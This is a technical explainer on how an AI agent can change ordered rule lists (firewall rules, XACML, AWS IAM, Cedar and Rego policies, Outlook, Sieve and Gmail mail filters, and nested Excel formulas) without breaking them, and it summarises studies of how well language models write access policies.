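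An atomic change can still be wrong. If the file does not begin with a command to clear the old table, nftables keeps the old rules and adds the new ones, which produces duplicates. If the old list ends with "deny everything", the new rules below it have no effect. Red Hat warns that clearing the entire rule set may affect rules that other tools installed.

Changes to several devices rarely take effect at the same instant. If a company moves the block on the payroll host from one firewall to another on the same path, and the agent removes the old block first, the host is open until the new one is active. In *Abstractions for network update*, Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) propose updates that guarantee the network handles each packet entirely by the old configuration or entirely by the new one. Where that guarantee isn't available, the agent should add the new block before it removes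 the old one, and check every intermediate state against the standing requirements. Juniper also offers a two-step commit, which prepares the change on several devices in advance and then activates it at a chosen time. This shortens the gap, but the agent still needs to check it.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

An agent should try an edit on a few devices first. Bilal and colleagues include this among the safeguards for any change an agent makes, along with triggers for rolling it back. The choice of devices matters as much as their number. In the Cloudflare outage of 2022, the rollout reached the vulnerable type of data centre last. An agent can compute the behavioural diff for each device, group devices with similar results, and test one from each group. A small first stage doesn't always limit the damage, since the 2026 leak came from a single router.

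A timed rollback protects against edits that cut off the operator's access. With Juniper's "commit confirmed" command, the router applies a change, then restores the previous configuration unless someone confirms the change within ten minutes. Automated tools can do the same through the management protocol NETCONF, as Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains.

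The agent should confirm the edit only after opening a new management connection, because its existing connection may keep working even if the edit blocks all new ones. Before confirming, it should also test the distinguishing cases the user approved, including those that should stay blocked. If the agent confirms as soon as the office can reach the application servers, the rollback will never undo the error of entry 25. Exclusive mode helps here too, because a colleague's ordinary commit during the ten minutes may count as the confirmation.

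Some devices have no timed rollback, and those that do can fail to roll back. Before a risky edit, the agent should check that an administrator can get in without relying on the rules being changed, such as through a direct console connection. It should also save the old list somewhere it can still reach if the firewall stops responding.

### Watching the rules after the change

Once the edit is live, the agent should read the running list back and repeat the three checks on it, because the device may have placed or interpreted an entry differently from what the agent requested. Then it can watch the hit counts, which show how many packets each rule has decided.

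If N is entry 35, its count should rise as the office starts to use the application servers, and rule 3's count should keep rising with each blocked attempt to reach the payroll host. If rule 3's count stops rising while N's rises, N may be matching packets that rule 3 used to block. If N's count is zero, an earlier rule could be matching its packets, or nobody may have used the new access yet, so the agent should send a test packet to find out.

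Hit counts reveal an open port only after somebody has used it. If no one tries the payroll host for a month, entries 25 and 35 will produce the same counts all month, although the behavioural diff shows how they differ before the edit is live. Counts are more useful for large mistakes. During the Miami leak, a sudden rise in discarded traffic would have been a clear sign of trouble, and an alarm on it might have alerted the network team sooner than the 15 minutes they took to start investigating.

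## Policy engines: combining rules and languages without rule order

An agent editing a firewall has to choose a position for rule N because the order of the rules decides which one applies when they conflict. Many applications instead resolve conflicts with a combining rule, a fixed principle such as "any deny wins". These applications usually use a policy engine, a program that checks each request against a set of rules and returns a decision for the application to enforce. A request includes who wants access (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to act on (the resource), and circumstances such as the time of day.

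### XACML's combining algorithms

XACML, a policy language based on XML, lets policy authors choose the combining algorithm. In the standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), policies contain rules and policy sets contain policies. Every policy and policy set specifies an algorithm for combining the results of its parts into one. The combined result is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (nothing matched) or Indeterminate (usually because of an error).

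The table shows the results of four of the algorithms when the office machine tries to reach the payroll host on port 443. Rule 2 permits the connection and rule 3 denies it. Only-one-applicable works on policies, not single rules, so the table treats each rule as a separate policy.

| Algorithm | How it combines results | Payroll packet, port 443 | Can order change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
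| Deny-overrides | one Deny outweighs any number of Permits | Deny | no |
| Permit-overrides | one Permit outweighs any number of Denies | Permit | no |
| First-applicable | the first part that applies decides | Permit | yes |
| Only-one-applicable | two or more applicable policies produce an error | Indeterminate | no |

The first-applicable combining rule is the same as first match, so an agent editing a policy that uses it has to choose a rule's position, as it would on a firewall.

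Deny-overrides and permit-overrides also have "ordered" versions, which evaluate the parts in the listed order but give the same decision. The order can still affect obligations, which are tasks, such as sending a notification, that the application must carry out along with the decision. Permit-overrides stops at the first Permit it finds, so the order can determine which obligations come with that Permit. If the application can't carry out an obligation, it must refuse access, so in rare cases the order could still decide whether somebody gets in.

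Errors can also change the decision. Suppose the engine can't evaluate rule 3 because some information is missing, while rule 2 permits the request. Deny-overrides then returns Indeterminate, because rule 3 might have denied the request. If the enclosing policy set uses "deny-unless-permit", the final decision is Deny. If it uses "permit-unless-deny", the final decision is Permit, and the engine allows access to the payroll host despite the error.

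### How priority returns in nested policies

A policy set can contain other policy sets, each with its own algorithm. Suppose the network team's policy contains rule N, the payroll team's policy contains rule 3, and both policies use deny-overrides. When an office machine tries to reach the payroll host on port 8080, the network policy returns Permit and the payroll policy returns Deny, so the algorithm of the policy set containing them decides the outcome. Deny-overrides blocks the request, permit-overrides allows it under rule N, and first-applicable uses the result of whichever policy comes first in the set.

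An agent that read only the payroll policy would see "deny-overrides" and might wrongly conclude that nothing could override rule 3. It has to check every combining algorithm between the rule and the top of the tree.

XACML also lets users define their own algorithms. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* describes on-permit-apply-second, in which each part's position determines its role. If the first part permits, the second part decides. Otherwise, the third part decides, or the result is NotApplicable if there is no third part. Swapping the first part with another would turn a test into a decision.

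OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, merges policies and policy sets, so one list can mix rules and nested policies. It keeps first-applicable but drops only-one-applicable, the one standard algorithm that reported an overlap between policies instead of resolving it.

### AWS IAM, Cedar and Rego

AWS controls access to its cloud resources through Identity and Access Management (IAM). IAM denies requests by default, an explicit allow can grant them, and an explicit deny overrides any allow (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Evaluation logic*, a page for its notification service, adds that the order in which the engine evaluates policies does not matter.

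The reason is visible in the formal definition that Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, use. If A₁, …, Aₘ are the sets of requests that the allow statements match and D₁, …, Dₙ those that the deny statements match, the policy permits

(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₘ) − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ).

A union is the same in any order, so moving a statement changes nothing.

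Even without rule order, the outcome can depend on how policies are layered. An administrator can attach a permissions boundary to a user, and AWS then grants only what both the boundary and the user's own policies allow. An agent can add a correct allow statement that has no effect because the boundary doesn't allow the same action. Removing a boundary can give the user more access even though no allow statement has changed.

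Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, has the same combining rule. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cedar policy as a set of "permit" and "forbid" rules. The engine grants a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. Each rule can have a "when" condition and an "unless" condition, and exceptions fit naturally in the "unless" condition.

One broad permit can reverse Cedar's default of denying requests. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generated Cedar rules to control a medical AI agent, including one called "default_allow". If such a rule matches every request, adding another permit has no effect, and only forbid rules can change the outcome. An agent should check for a rule like this before relying on the default.

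Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, has no built-in way to combine permits and denials. Policy writers define values such as "allow" and "deny" and decide how they relate. A deny rule has no effect unless the allow rule refers to it or the application checks it separately. Rule order doesn't matter except in chains of "else" branches, which the engine tries in sequence.

Policy authors also have to write the default themselves, usually as "default allow := false". *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) points out that without that line, a request that matches no allow rule gets the answer "undefined". Some applications may treat this as permission. Before editing Rego, an agent therefore needs to know which value the application reads and what the application does if that value is missing.

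### The payroll rules under "any deny wins"

If an agent copied the six rules into Cedar unchanged, rule 3 would now override rule 2, so the office would lose access to port 443 on the payroll host. Rule 6 would deny every request, because a catch-all denial overrides every permit.

A correct translation leaves the permits unchanged and subtracts from each denial everything matched by the permits that were above it. The engine's default replaces rule 6.

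| Old rule | Under "any deny wins" |
|---|---|
| 1 | deny TCP port 22 from the quarantined subnet to anywhere |
| 2 | permit TCP port 443 from the office to the application servers |
| 3 | deny everything to the payroll host, **except TCP port 443 from the office** |
| 4 | unnecessary |
| 5 | permit all TCP from the office to the second server network |
| 6 | the engine's default |

This works for any first-match list. If a permit was the first rule to match a packet, any denial that also matched came later in the list and now excludes that packet, so the packet still gets through. If a denial was the first to match, no permit above it matched the packet, so the denial still applies.

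In Cedar, rules 2 and 3 could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Network::"office",
  action == Action::"connect",
  resource in Network::"application-servers"
) when { context.protocol == "TCP" && context.port == 443 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"connect",
  resource == Host::"payroll"
) unless {
  principal in Network::"office" &&
  context.protocol == "TCP" && context.port == 443
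};
```

IAM authors write exceptions into denials too. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician's storage policy both allows and denies everyone read access to every file, so nobody can read anything. Adding another allow statement would not change this. To publish some songs and lyrics, the musician has to change the denial to cover every file except those in two folders, which can be done with IAM's NotResource element.

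### What the user still has to decide

Rule N is now a permit with no position in an order. Once the agent adds it, the office can reach the application servers, but rules 1 and 3 still block quarantined logins and most access to the payroll host. N had the same effect on the firewall when it was placed directly above rule 6. Here, the agent can't open the payroll host just by putting N in the wrong place.

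But the agent still doesn't know whether the user wants N to override the payroll denial. If so, the agent has to widen the exception in rule 3 from port 443 to all TCP ports. To allow quarantined logins, it has to add an exception to rule 1. It can make either change without the other, so all four combinations are possible, whereas placing N at a single position in the firewall's rules could produce only three. A quarantined login to the payroll host matches both denials, so it needs an exception in each.

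If the agent doesn't ask, the likely error is that a connection stays blocked. The file-permission study by Reeder and colleagues suggests that the user may not realise this at once, so the agent should report which denials still limit N.

A new denial carries the opposite risk, because it overrides every existing permit. If a user asks to block remote desktop from one office subnet to all servers, the denial also removes the access that rule 5 gives to the second server network. The agent has to ask whether the user wants that, and write an exception if they don't.

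### Whether to convert a list before editing it

Converting an ordered list is attractive mainly because people can then review each rule more or less on its own. A change that makes an exception to the payroll denial appears as an edit to that denial, where the payroll team is likely to look. Administrators would probably also welcome fewer conflicts. Beckerle and Martucci (2013) interviewed seven system administrators from four organisations for *Formal Definitions for Usable Access Control Rule Sets*. The administrators described conflicting rules as the most annoying maintenance problem. One, at an organisation with about 1,000 employees, estimated that meetings about changes to access rules took a full working day every month.

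Removing rule order makes conditions longer. A denial may need an exception for every overlapping permit that used to be above it, so ten denials below 20 permits could need up to 200 exceptions. If a system's conditions accept only address blocks, each exception can also split one rule into many.

An exception can remain after the reason for it is gone. If someone deletes rule 2, the office loses access to port 443 on the payroll host, but the exception in rule 3 stays. Adding N later then reopens the port, although nobody asked for that. In the original first-match list, with N directly above rule 6, rule 3 would have kept the port closed.

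A stricter conversion makes the rules disjoint, so that no case matches two of them and even a first-match device gives the same result in any order. Liu and colleagues, who study rules that route questions to language models, describe two ways to do this. One adds "AND NOT" conditions that exclude the cases of higher-priority rules. The other, based on firewall decision diagrams, replaces the list with a decision tree. In their example, whoever writes the tree must add a separate branch for questions that count as both mathematics and science, and the compiler rejects a tree with an unreachable branch or no final "else". Liu and colleagues list the tree as future work, so they have not measured how large such trees become.

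Misherghi and colleagues compared firewall orders using blocks that are also disjoint, and in real lists the number of blocks often grew no faster than the number of rules. An agent could therefore probably convert many lists without making them much larger, but it should calculate the converted list before proposing it.

Converting ordered rules to order-free ones also preserves unintended results of the original order. The "AND NOT" repair that Liu and colleagues suggest adds "not mathematics" to the science rule, so the quantum tunnelling question still goes to the mathematics model, even though a classifier scored it higher for science. Converting the firewall list writes "except port 443 from the office" into the payroll denial, even if rule 2 stood above rule 3 by mistake. This makes the exception easier to notice, but also makes it look deliberate.

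An agent should not convert a live list to make one edit. A first-match firewall can't run "any deny wins" rules, and rewriting the rules so that none overlap could change most of the list just to insert one permit. The agent can learn what each rule decides from its effective matches, without changing the list. Conversion makes more sense as a separate project, for example when a company moves to a policy engine. The behavioural diff should then be empty, and the owner of each denial should confirm the exceptions that the conversion exposed.

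### How well models write these policies

Without rule order, models still have to work out what a requirement means. Vatsa and colleagues built AutoCedar to settle this before a model writes the policy. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves a short condition for each requirement. From these the system calculates a "floor", the requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", the most that it may allow:

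floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling.

A model then writes the Cedar policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against both limits. If the policy fails, the model gets feedback on whether to tighten or loosen it, usually with an example request that shows the error.

In the paper's example, a musician shares an album. The producer "may also download any track", but "no one may download a track that is under embargo". Someone has to decide whether the embargo applies to the producer, which is the same kind of question as whether N overrides the payroll denial. AutoCedar records the decision for review. If the conditions for some access contradict one another, it reports the contradiction instead of letting a forbid rule silently decide the outcome.

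The main test compared AutoCedar with a direct prompt on 200 cases. Both used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and received the same requirement and the same schema, which lists the available types of users, actions and resources. A policy counted as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy. AutoCedar produced a correct policy in 178 cases (89%) and the direct prompt in 132 (66%).

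Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy satisfied its target but the target was wrong, and in 17 of these the floor included access that the reference policy denies. Most of the failures were therefore misreadings that granted too much access, which no check against the same target could catch. Real documents may cause more misreadings, because the test requirements, which a model wrote from structured specifications, were unusually explicit. The researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

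AutoCedar also did better than direct generation on requests drawn from real requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. Its schemas could express 270 of 316 requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly.

AutoCedar keeps a log linking each sentence to its conditions and rules for use in later edits. If a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the system reopens that condition, keeps the other approvals and checks the whole new policy. An agent that maintains any rule list could use such a log to learn why a denial exists.

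#### Exceptions that lift the wrong restriction

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives an example of how an exception can go wrong without any rule order. A company wants its finance managers to make payments only in business hours. Each invoice must also have approval, unless the manager is working from the company network. A model might write the network exception as a separate permit and leave out the business-hours condition. The exception should remove only the approval requirement, but this permit also lets managers on the company network issue payments at night.

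They tested models on 375 such scenarios, with one attempt each and no feedback. GPT-6 Astra wrote a fully correct policy in 33.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 30.7%. Over 97% of their policies were valid Cedar, so a validity check would have passed nearly all the wrong ones.

RAISE is a method for training small models. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 2.7% before training and 42.9% after learning from verified policies. In a further stage, the model made eight attempts at each requirement. When all eight failed, the training program showed it a failed check, with an example request if there was one, and let it try again. The training program then trained the model to produce the successful answers without this hint. This stage raised the score to 46.9%.

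The small model's lead over the frontier models is weak evidence of its general ability, because the test scenarios came from the same 44 domain templates as its training data. The scores measure agreement with targets that AutoCedar built, some of which may be wrong. Even so, a success rate of about a third is far too low for an agent to install its first attempt unchecked.

#### Rego

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits each requirement into parts such as subject, action and condition, then generates Rego and tests for it. The pipeline accepted 389 of 485 statements, and 371 of the resulting policies compiled. Of these, 82.2% passed the tests for requests they should allow, and 98.9% passed the tests for requests they should deny. The 98.9% figure is weak evidence because a policy that denied everything would pass every such test. The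 pipeline also derives the tests from its own reading of the statement, so a misreading can affect the policy and its tests in the same way.

Their other paper compares a pipeline of the same design with a single prompt to the same Claude model. The pipeline produced policies that passed all the checks for 50.3% of 372 statements, and the single prompt did so for 15.3%. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the pipeline scored 90.9% and the single prompt 74.0%.

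Eight of the 77 statements were prohibitions. The pipeline wrote a proper deny rule for seven of them, and the single prompt did so for three. For the other five, the single prompt often produced only the default refusal. That default still refuses the request, so Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy go too far when they conclude that such a policy "enforces nothing". The danger comes when someone adds a broad permit and no deny rule limits it. Until then a deny rule is redundant, as rule 3 on the firewall is until someone adds N.

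#### Semantic drift

Models can also change a policy's meaning while translating it. In their study of AWS policies, Vatsa and colleagues call this semantic drift. For example, a model asked to let developers read project files might let them read everything whose name begins with "project-" instead of only the contents of one folder.

In one experiment, models explained 587 AWS policies in words and then, in a fresh conversation, rebuilt each policy from the explanation alone. A solver compared the result with the original. The best model, Grok 3, rebuilt 93.7% of the policies exactly, while models without step-by-step reasoning rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8%. The reasoning models' explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were over 90% similar, even for a model that rebuilt only 36% of the policies correctly. A user who approves an edit because the agent's explanation sounds right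 may therefore approve a policy that does something else.

The reasoning models were also poor at predicting decisions. They correctly predicted whether a policy would allow or deny particular requests 59–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are now old, but an agent doesn't need to predict decisions when the policy engine can compute them.

### Checking a change for new access

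Analysers for these languages compute the behavioural diff with an SMT solver, one direction at a time. To find new access, the solver searches for a request that the new policy permits and the old one does not. Vatsa and colleagues use this comparison for AWS policies, and AWS's own analyser, Zelkova, also uses SMT solving. Cedar's symbolic compiler can check whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits, and returns a counterexample if not. When Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from the album policy by hand, the compiler found a request in which a producer downloads an embargoed track.

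Adding N always fails a plain test for new access, because N is meant to grant access. The agent should add a third condition, "the user did not request it". If the agent has widened the payroll exception by mistake, the solver can then return the connection from 10.1.7.20 to the payroll host on port 8080.

Simpler checks catch fewer errors. Mondl and colleagues automatically test generated Cedar policies for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that never apply. The finance policy with the faulty network exception could pass all three tests.

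The analyser also needs every policy that affects the request. If the agent compares two versions of a user's own IAM policy but leaves out the permissions boundary, the analyser may report new access that the boundary blocks. If the agent also removes the boundary in the same edit, the comparison may miss access that the user gains.

A single counterexample doesn't show how much has changed. PolicySummarizer, which Vatsa and colleagues built for AWS policies, computes the full set of requests that differ and has a language model simplify the description. It then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one, and returns the exact one if the match falls below a user-set threshold. In their user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. But a summary that passes the threshold can still leave out a few requests, and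 one of them could involve the payroll host. An agent can show the summary to the reviewer, but it should base its own check on the solver's exact answer.

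## Mail filters and spreadsheet formulas

A solver can compare two versions of an access policy for every possible request. People who change mail filters and spreadsheets seldom have such a tool, and few of them are specialists. But old messages are still in the mailbox and past orders are still in the sheet, so an agent helping them can usually run the old and new filters or formulas on plenty of real cases and compare the results.

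### How mail systems order their rules

Sieve is a standard language for mail filters, which a server runs when it delivers a message. *RFC 5228* (Guenther and Showalter, 2008) defines a script as a sequence of commands. In a chain of "if", "elsif" and "else" commands, the server runs only the first block whose test is true (first match). Several separate "if" commands can act on the same message. A "stop" command ends all processing, so the commands below it have no effect.

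A message stays in the inbox if no command files, forwards, keeps or discards it. Guenther and Showalter call this default the implicit keep, and they include it because people who write filters tend to miss cases. The "redirect" command, which forwards a message, cancels the implicit keep, so the user has no copy unless another command saves one. The "discard" command only cancels the implicit keep. So if one rule discards a message and another files it, and neither stops the script, the message ends up in the folder regardless of which rule comes first.

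Order in Sieve matters mainly through "stop" and "elsif". The standard doesn't specify whether a server must file and forward a message in the script's order, so the mail server Exim may use a different one. Guenther and Showalter recommend that servers let a script forward a message only once, unless somebody needs more. Exceeding the limit causes an error that stops the script, so a new forwarding rule can break an older one for messages that match both.

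Outlook applies inbox rules in the order the user lists them, according to Microsoft. If a rule matches a message and its "Stop processing more rules" option is on, Outlook ignores all the rules below it. If the option is off, later rules that match also act on the message. Outlook on the web turns the option on by default, while users of the new Outlook for Windows have to select it. The Outlook specialist Poremsky, in *Avoid duplicate messages caused by Outlook's Rules Wizard*, advises putting rules that should combine with others at the top with the option off, and turning it on for any rule that should be the last to act.

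The duplicates arise on Microsoft's Exchange server, which runs many of Outlook's rules. Microsoft specifies that if two rules move the same message to different folders, the server puts a copy in each. If a rule permanently deletes a message, the server evaluates no later rules except out-of-office rules. But when a user chooses "delete", Outlook creates a rule that moves the message to Deleted Items, according to the Microsoft Exchange Team's *How do Exchange Server rules work?* (2007). A later rule can probably still act on that message unless "stop" is on.

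Exchange gives each rule a sequence number and runs the rules from lowest to highest. If two rules have the same number, the server can run them in any order, according to Microsoft's *2.2.1.3.1.2 PidTagRuleSequence Property*. An agent that creates rules through Microsoft's programming interface can set both this number and the "stop" option. The sample code in Microsoft's *New-MgUserMailFolderMessageRule* gives a forwarding rule the number 2 and turns "stop" on. An agent that changes only the names and addresses in the sample keeps both of these priority settings, even though nobody chose them for this mailbox.

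Gmail's personal filters have no order that a user or an agent can set. Google's *REST Resource* lists a filter's parts as an identifier, criteria and actions, with no priority number or "stop". A filter can forward a message and add or remove labels, which Gmail uses instead of folders. Archiving a message means removing its "inbox" label, as Google's *Manage Gmail filters* explains. Two filters can therefore label the same message without conflict, but they conflict if one marks it as important and the other removes that mark. The agent then has to exclude the message from one filter's criteria, much as it would add an exception to a deny rule in a policy language without rule order.

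The Gmail API can create, read and delete filters but not change them, and deletion is permanent. To edit a filter, an agent should save a copy of the old one, create the new one, and then delete the old one. If it deleted the old one first, a message could arrive while neither filter exists.

Companies that use Gmail can also have organisation-wide settings. According to Google, Gmail evaluates these settings independently, then resolves any conflicts between their consequences. Rejection always takes precedence. If two settings would route a message differently, Gmail applies the more specific one, so a department's own setting overrides one inherited from the whole company. If both are equally specific, Gmail applies the older one. An agent can therefore add a correct setting that has no effect because it conflicts with an older one. Google advises administrators not to rely on age and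 to write rules that work in any order. Default routing, a separate group of settings, has numbered priorities, but a setting that rejects mail always comes first, according to Google's *Set up Default routing for your organization*.

### Forwarding a supplier's invoices

Suppose a user has two Outlook rules, both set to "stop processing more rules". The first deletes mail from a sender of fake invoices. The second moves all mail from Halden Paper, a supplier, to a folder called Suppliers. The user asks an agent to "forward invoices to accounting". The agent writes a rule, without the "stop" setting, that forwards any message with "invoice" in the subject. The agent could put the new rule before, between or after the existing two.

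| Message | New rule first | Between the two | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice from the blocked sender | forwarded, then deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Halden invoice | forwarded and filed | forwarded and filed | filed, **not forwarded** |
| Halden delivery note | filed | filed | filed |
| Invoice from another supplier | forwarded, stays in inbox | forwarded, stays in inbox | forwarded, stays in inbox |

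Only the middle position sends accounting every real invoice and no fake ones. In *Filters*, the mail provider regfish warns customers about the error in the last column, saying that users who put a rule for invoices below a general rule for a sender will wonder why the invoice rule never fires. Other suppliers' invoices would still reach accounting, so the user might not notice the error until Halden complains about late payment.

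The results in the table also depend on the "stop" options. If the new rule were in the middle position with "stop" on, Outlook would forward Halden's invoices but leave them in the inbox instead of filing them. If the rule for the blocked sender had "stop" off, accounting would probably get the fake invoices wherever the new rule went, because Outlook's "delete" only moves them to another folder.

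The new rule would also work in last position if the agent turned off "stop" on the Halden rule, but then every later rule could act on all of Halden's mail, including delivery notes. Microsoft's *Stop processing more rules in Outlook* gives an example in which one rule files messages about a wedding and the next deletes all messages with attachments. Without "stop" on the first rule, the second would delete any wedding message that has an attachment. Moving the new rule above the Halden rule is safer, because it affects only messages that the new rule matches.

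The agent also shouldn't treat "stop" as evidence of what the user wants, because someone who created the Halden rule in Outlook on the web may never have noticed the option.

In Sieve, the three rules could look like this:

```
require ["fileinto", "copy"];

if address :is "from" "billing@fake.example" {
  discard;
  stop;
}
if header :contains "subject" "invoice" {
  redirect :copy "accounting@company.example";
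}
if address :domain :is "from" "halden.example" {
  fileinto "Suppliers";
  stop;
}
```

":copy" comes from an extension to Sieve and makes "redirect" leave the implicit keep in place. Without it, an invoice from another supplier would go to accounting but not to the user's own mailbox. Adding a "keep" command to the invoice rule would prevent that, but would also leave a second copy of each Halden invoice in the inbox. The agent should check that the server supports the extension, because a server that doesn't will run none of the commands after the "require" line.

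Gmail filters have no order, so the agent should exclude the blocked sender in the forwarding filter's criteria. Gmail forwards only to addresses that the user has verified, so the agent may also need help verifying the address.

Even in the right place, the new rule may match too many messages. For example, it would send accounting a message with the subject "Re: invoice dispute, confidential". Nobody can recall a forwarded message, so the agent should ask the user before turning the rule on. It can look through the user's old mail for cases like this to ask about.

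### Replaying stored mail

In a replay, the agent works out what the old and new rules would each do with every stored message. This gives the behavioural diff, but only for messages the user has already received. The agent must record the actions without carrying them out, because a rule that forwards invoices could otherwise send accounting a year of old ones in a few minutes.

The mail server Dovecot includes two tools that can do this for Sieve. `sieve-test` runs a script on one saved message and prints the resulting actions. Even with execution turned on, it never sends anything to other mail servers (*sieve-test(1)*). `sieve-filter` runs a script on a whole mailbox and by default only prints what it would do (*sieve-filter(1)*). Its manual calls the tool experimental and warns that a small bug combined with the wrong options could discard the wrong messages. An agent should therefore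 leave the options for execution and write access off, and work on a copy of the mail.

The second tool processes one mailbox at a time, so the agent has to choose the right folders. Running it only on the inbox would miss every Halden invoice, because the existing rule has moved them all to Suppliers.

Outlook's "Run Rules Now" command carries out the rules' actions, so it can't substitute for a replay. To avoid sending anything, an agent can download the messages and evaluate both rule lists in a short program of its own. The program may implement a condition incorrectly, so the agent should first check that the program reproduces what the existing rules did with recent mail. People also misunderstand conditions. In an example from the Exchange Team, a rule for mail "from" a mailing list matches everything that any member of the list sends, but users usually want the mail sent to the list.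 A replay would reveal this mistake because the results would include private messages from colleagues.

Gmail users can preview a filter by searching for its criteria before creating it, as Google's *Create rules to filter your emails* suggests. An agent can also run this search for each existing filter and compare the results to find messages that match more than one. Gmail's search omits spam and deleted mail unless the query includes them. A new forwarding filter affects only new messages, so creating one does not forward old mail.

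Suppose the replay of 6,000 messages shows that the new rule would forward 190. Of these, 40 are Halden invoices, 135 are invoices from other suppliers, and 15 only discuss invoices. The agent can show the user one message from each group and ask whether accounting should get messages that only discuss invoices. The user can answer without knowing about rule order.

But a replay can't include mail that no longer exists. If the user has emptied Deleted Items, the mailbox contains no fake invoices, so the first and middle positions give identical results on the stored mail. So the agent should add an invented test message for each pair of overlapping rules. Here, it needs one from the blocked sender with "invoice" in the subject.

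Rare messages may also be missing. If one message in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Stored messages can lack delivery details. Dovecot's single-message tool fills in a missing sender or recipient from the message's headers or with a placeholder, so a rule that tests the address used for delivery may behave differently in the replay unless the agent supplies the real address.

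### Branches that a formula never reaches

A nested IF formula is an ordered rule list in a single spreadsheet cell. Excel's IF function takes a test, a value to return if the test is true, and a value to return if it is false. The last of these can be another IF. Suppose a company calculates the discount on an order, whose value is in cell A1, with this formula:

```
=IF(A1>=1000, 5%, IF(A1>=5000, 10%, 0))
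```

For an order of 6,000, the first test is true, so the formula returns 5% and Excel never reaches the second test. No order can get 10%, because every number that is at least 5,000 is also at least 1,000. Firewall researchers would say that the first branch shadows the second. Testing the higher threshold first corrects the error:

```
=IF(A1>=5000, 10%, IF(A1>=1000, 5%, 0))
```

Microsoft explains the same point in a training video about sales commissions. The formula sets the commission at 5% for sales of at least 10,000 and 2% for sales of at least 5,000. The second test applies only if the first fails, so the second branch's effective matches are sales of at least 5,000 but less than 10,000.

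The newer IFS function puts the branches in a flat list:

```
=IFS(A1>=5000, 10%, A1>=1000, 5%, TRUE, 0)
```

IFS is easier to read, but it also returns the value for the first true test, so the order of the tests matters just as much. The final TRUE is the default rule. Without it, a purchase of 500 would return the error #N/A instead of no discount.

Microsoft's *IF function* calls IF statements the basis of many spreadsheet models and the root cause of many spreadsheet problems. *How to Excel* (2026), a guide from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, warns that deeply nested IFs make financial models fragile and hard to audit. An agent can make such a formula easier to check by printing its branches as a table, one per row, with the range each one actually decides.

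If the user asked for something else, the agent should report an unreachable branch instead of silently correcting it. In this example, customers with large orders have been getting a 5% discount, and the correction would double it. The company may want that, or it may have set its prices assuming they would get 5%.

### A discount for returning customers

Suppose the user approves the correction and then adds, "Returning customers get 8%." Cell B1 contains "yes" for a returning customer. The new branch could go in three places. The last three columns of the next table apply to returning customers.

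| Order value | Original formula | Corrected formula | 8% branch first | 8% branch second | 8% branch third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999.99 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 4,999.99 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

If the new branch comes first, a returning customer who orders 6,000 gets a smaller discount than a new customer. If it comes second, returning customers get the better of the two rates. If it comes third, their status helps only on orders below 1,000, which is probably not what the user meant. The user might instead want the discounts added together, for 18% on an order of 6,000, but no placement of the branch will produce that total.

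The agent can ask, "A returning customer places an order for 6,000. Should the discount be 8%, 10% or something else?" If the answer is 10%, the agent should tell the user that returning customers will get 8% on an order of 2,000, so that the user can object.

A formula can also take the better rate without depending on branch order:

```
=MAX(IF(A1>=5000, 10%, IF(A1>=1000, 5%, 0)), IF(B1="yes", 8%, 0))
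```

For now, this gives the same results as putting the 8% branch second. If the company later cuts its top rate to 7%, the ordered version will give a returning customer 7% on an order of 6,000, while the MAX version will give 8%. If the user says that returning customers should always get the better rate, the MAX version is the safer choice, because it puts that principle into the formula.

### Lookup tables and conditional formatting

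Many spreadsheets keep such rates in a table and find the right row with an approximate lookup, which is the default in Excel's VLOOKUP function. The lookup looks for the largest threshold that is not above the given value, and it requires the thresholds to be in ascending order. Suppose the table has thresholds of 0, 1,000 and 5,000 with rates of 0%, 5% and 10%, and a user asks for a 7% rate from 2,500. An agent might add the new row at the bottom and extend the lookup to include it.

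The thresholds are now 0, 1,000, 5,000 and 2,500. VLOOKUP uses a binary search. For an order of 6,000, it moves past 5,000 and then 2,500, and returns 7% from the last row. For an order of 3,000, it finds that 5,000 is too high, rules out every row below it, and returns 5%. The new rate therefore applies to orders of 5,000 or more instead of those from 2,500 up to 5,000, and Excel shows no error. The agent has to insert the row in the right place or sort the table. The newer XLOOKUP function can find the next smaller value in an unsorted table.

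Exact lookups also depend on order. If a customer appears twice in a list, VLOOKUP returns the first matching row, so sorting the list for another purpose can change the customer's rate.

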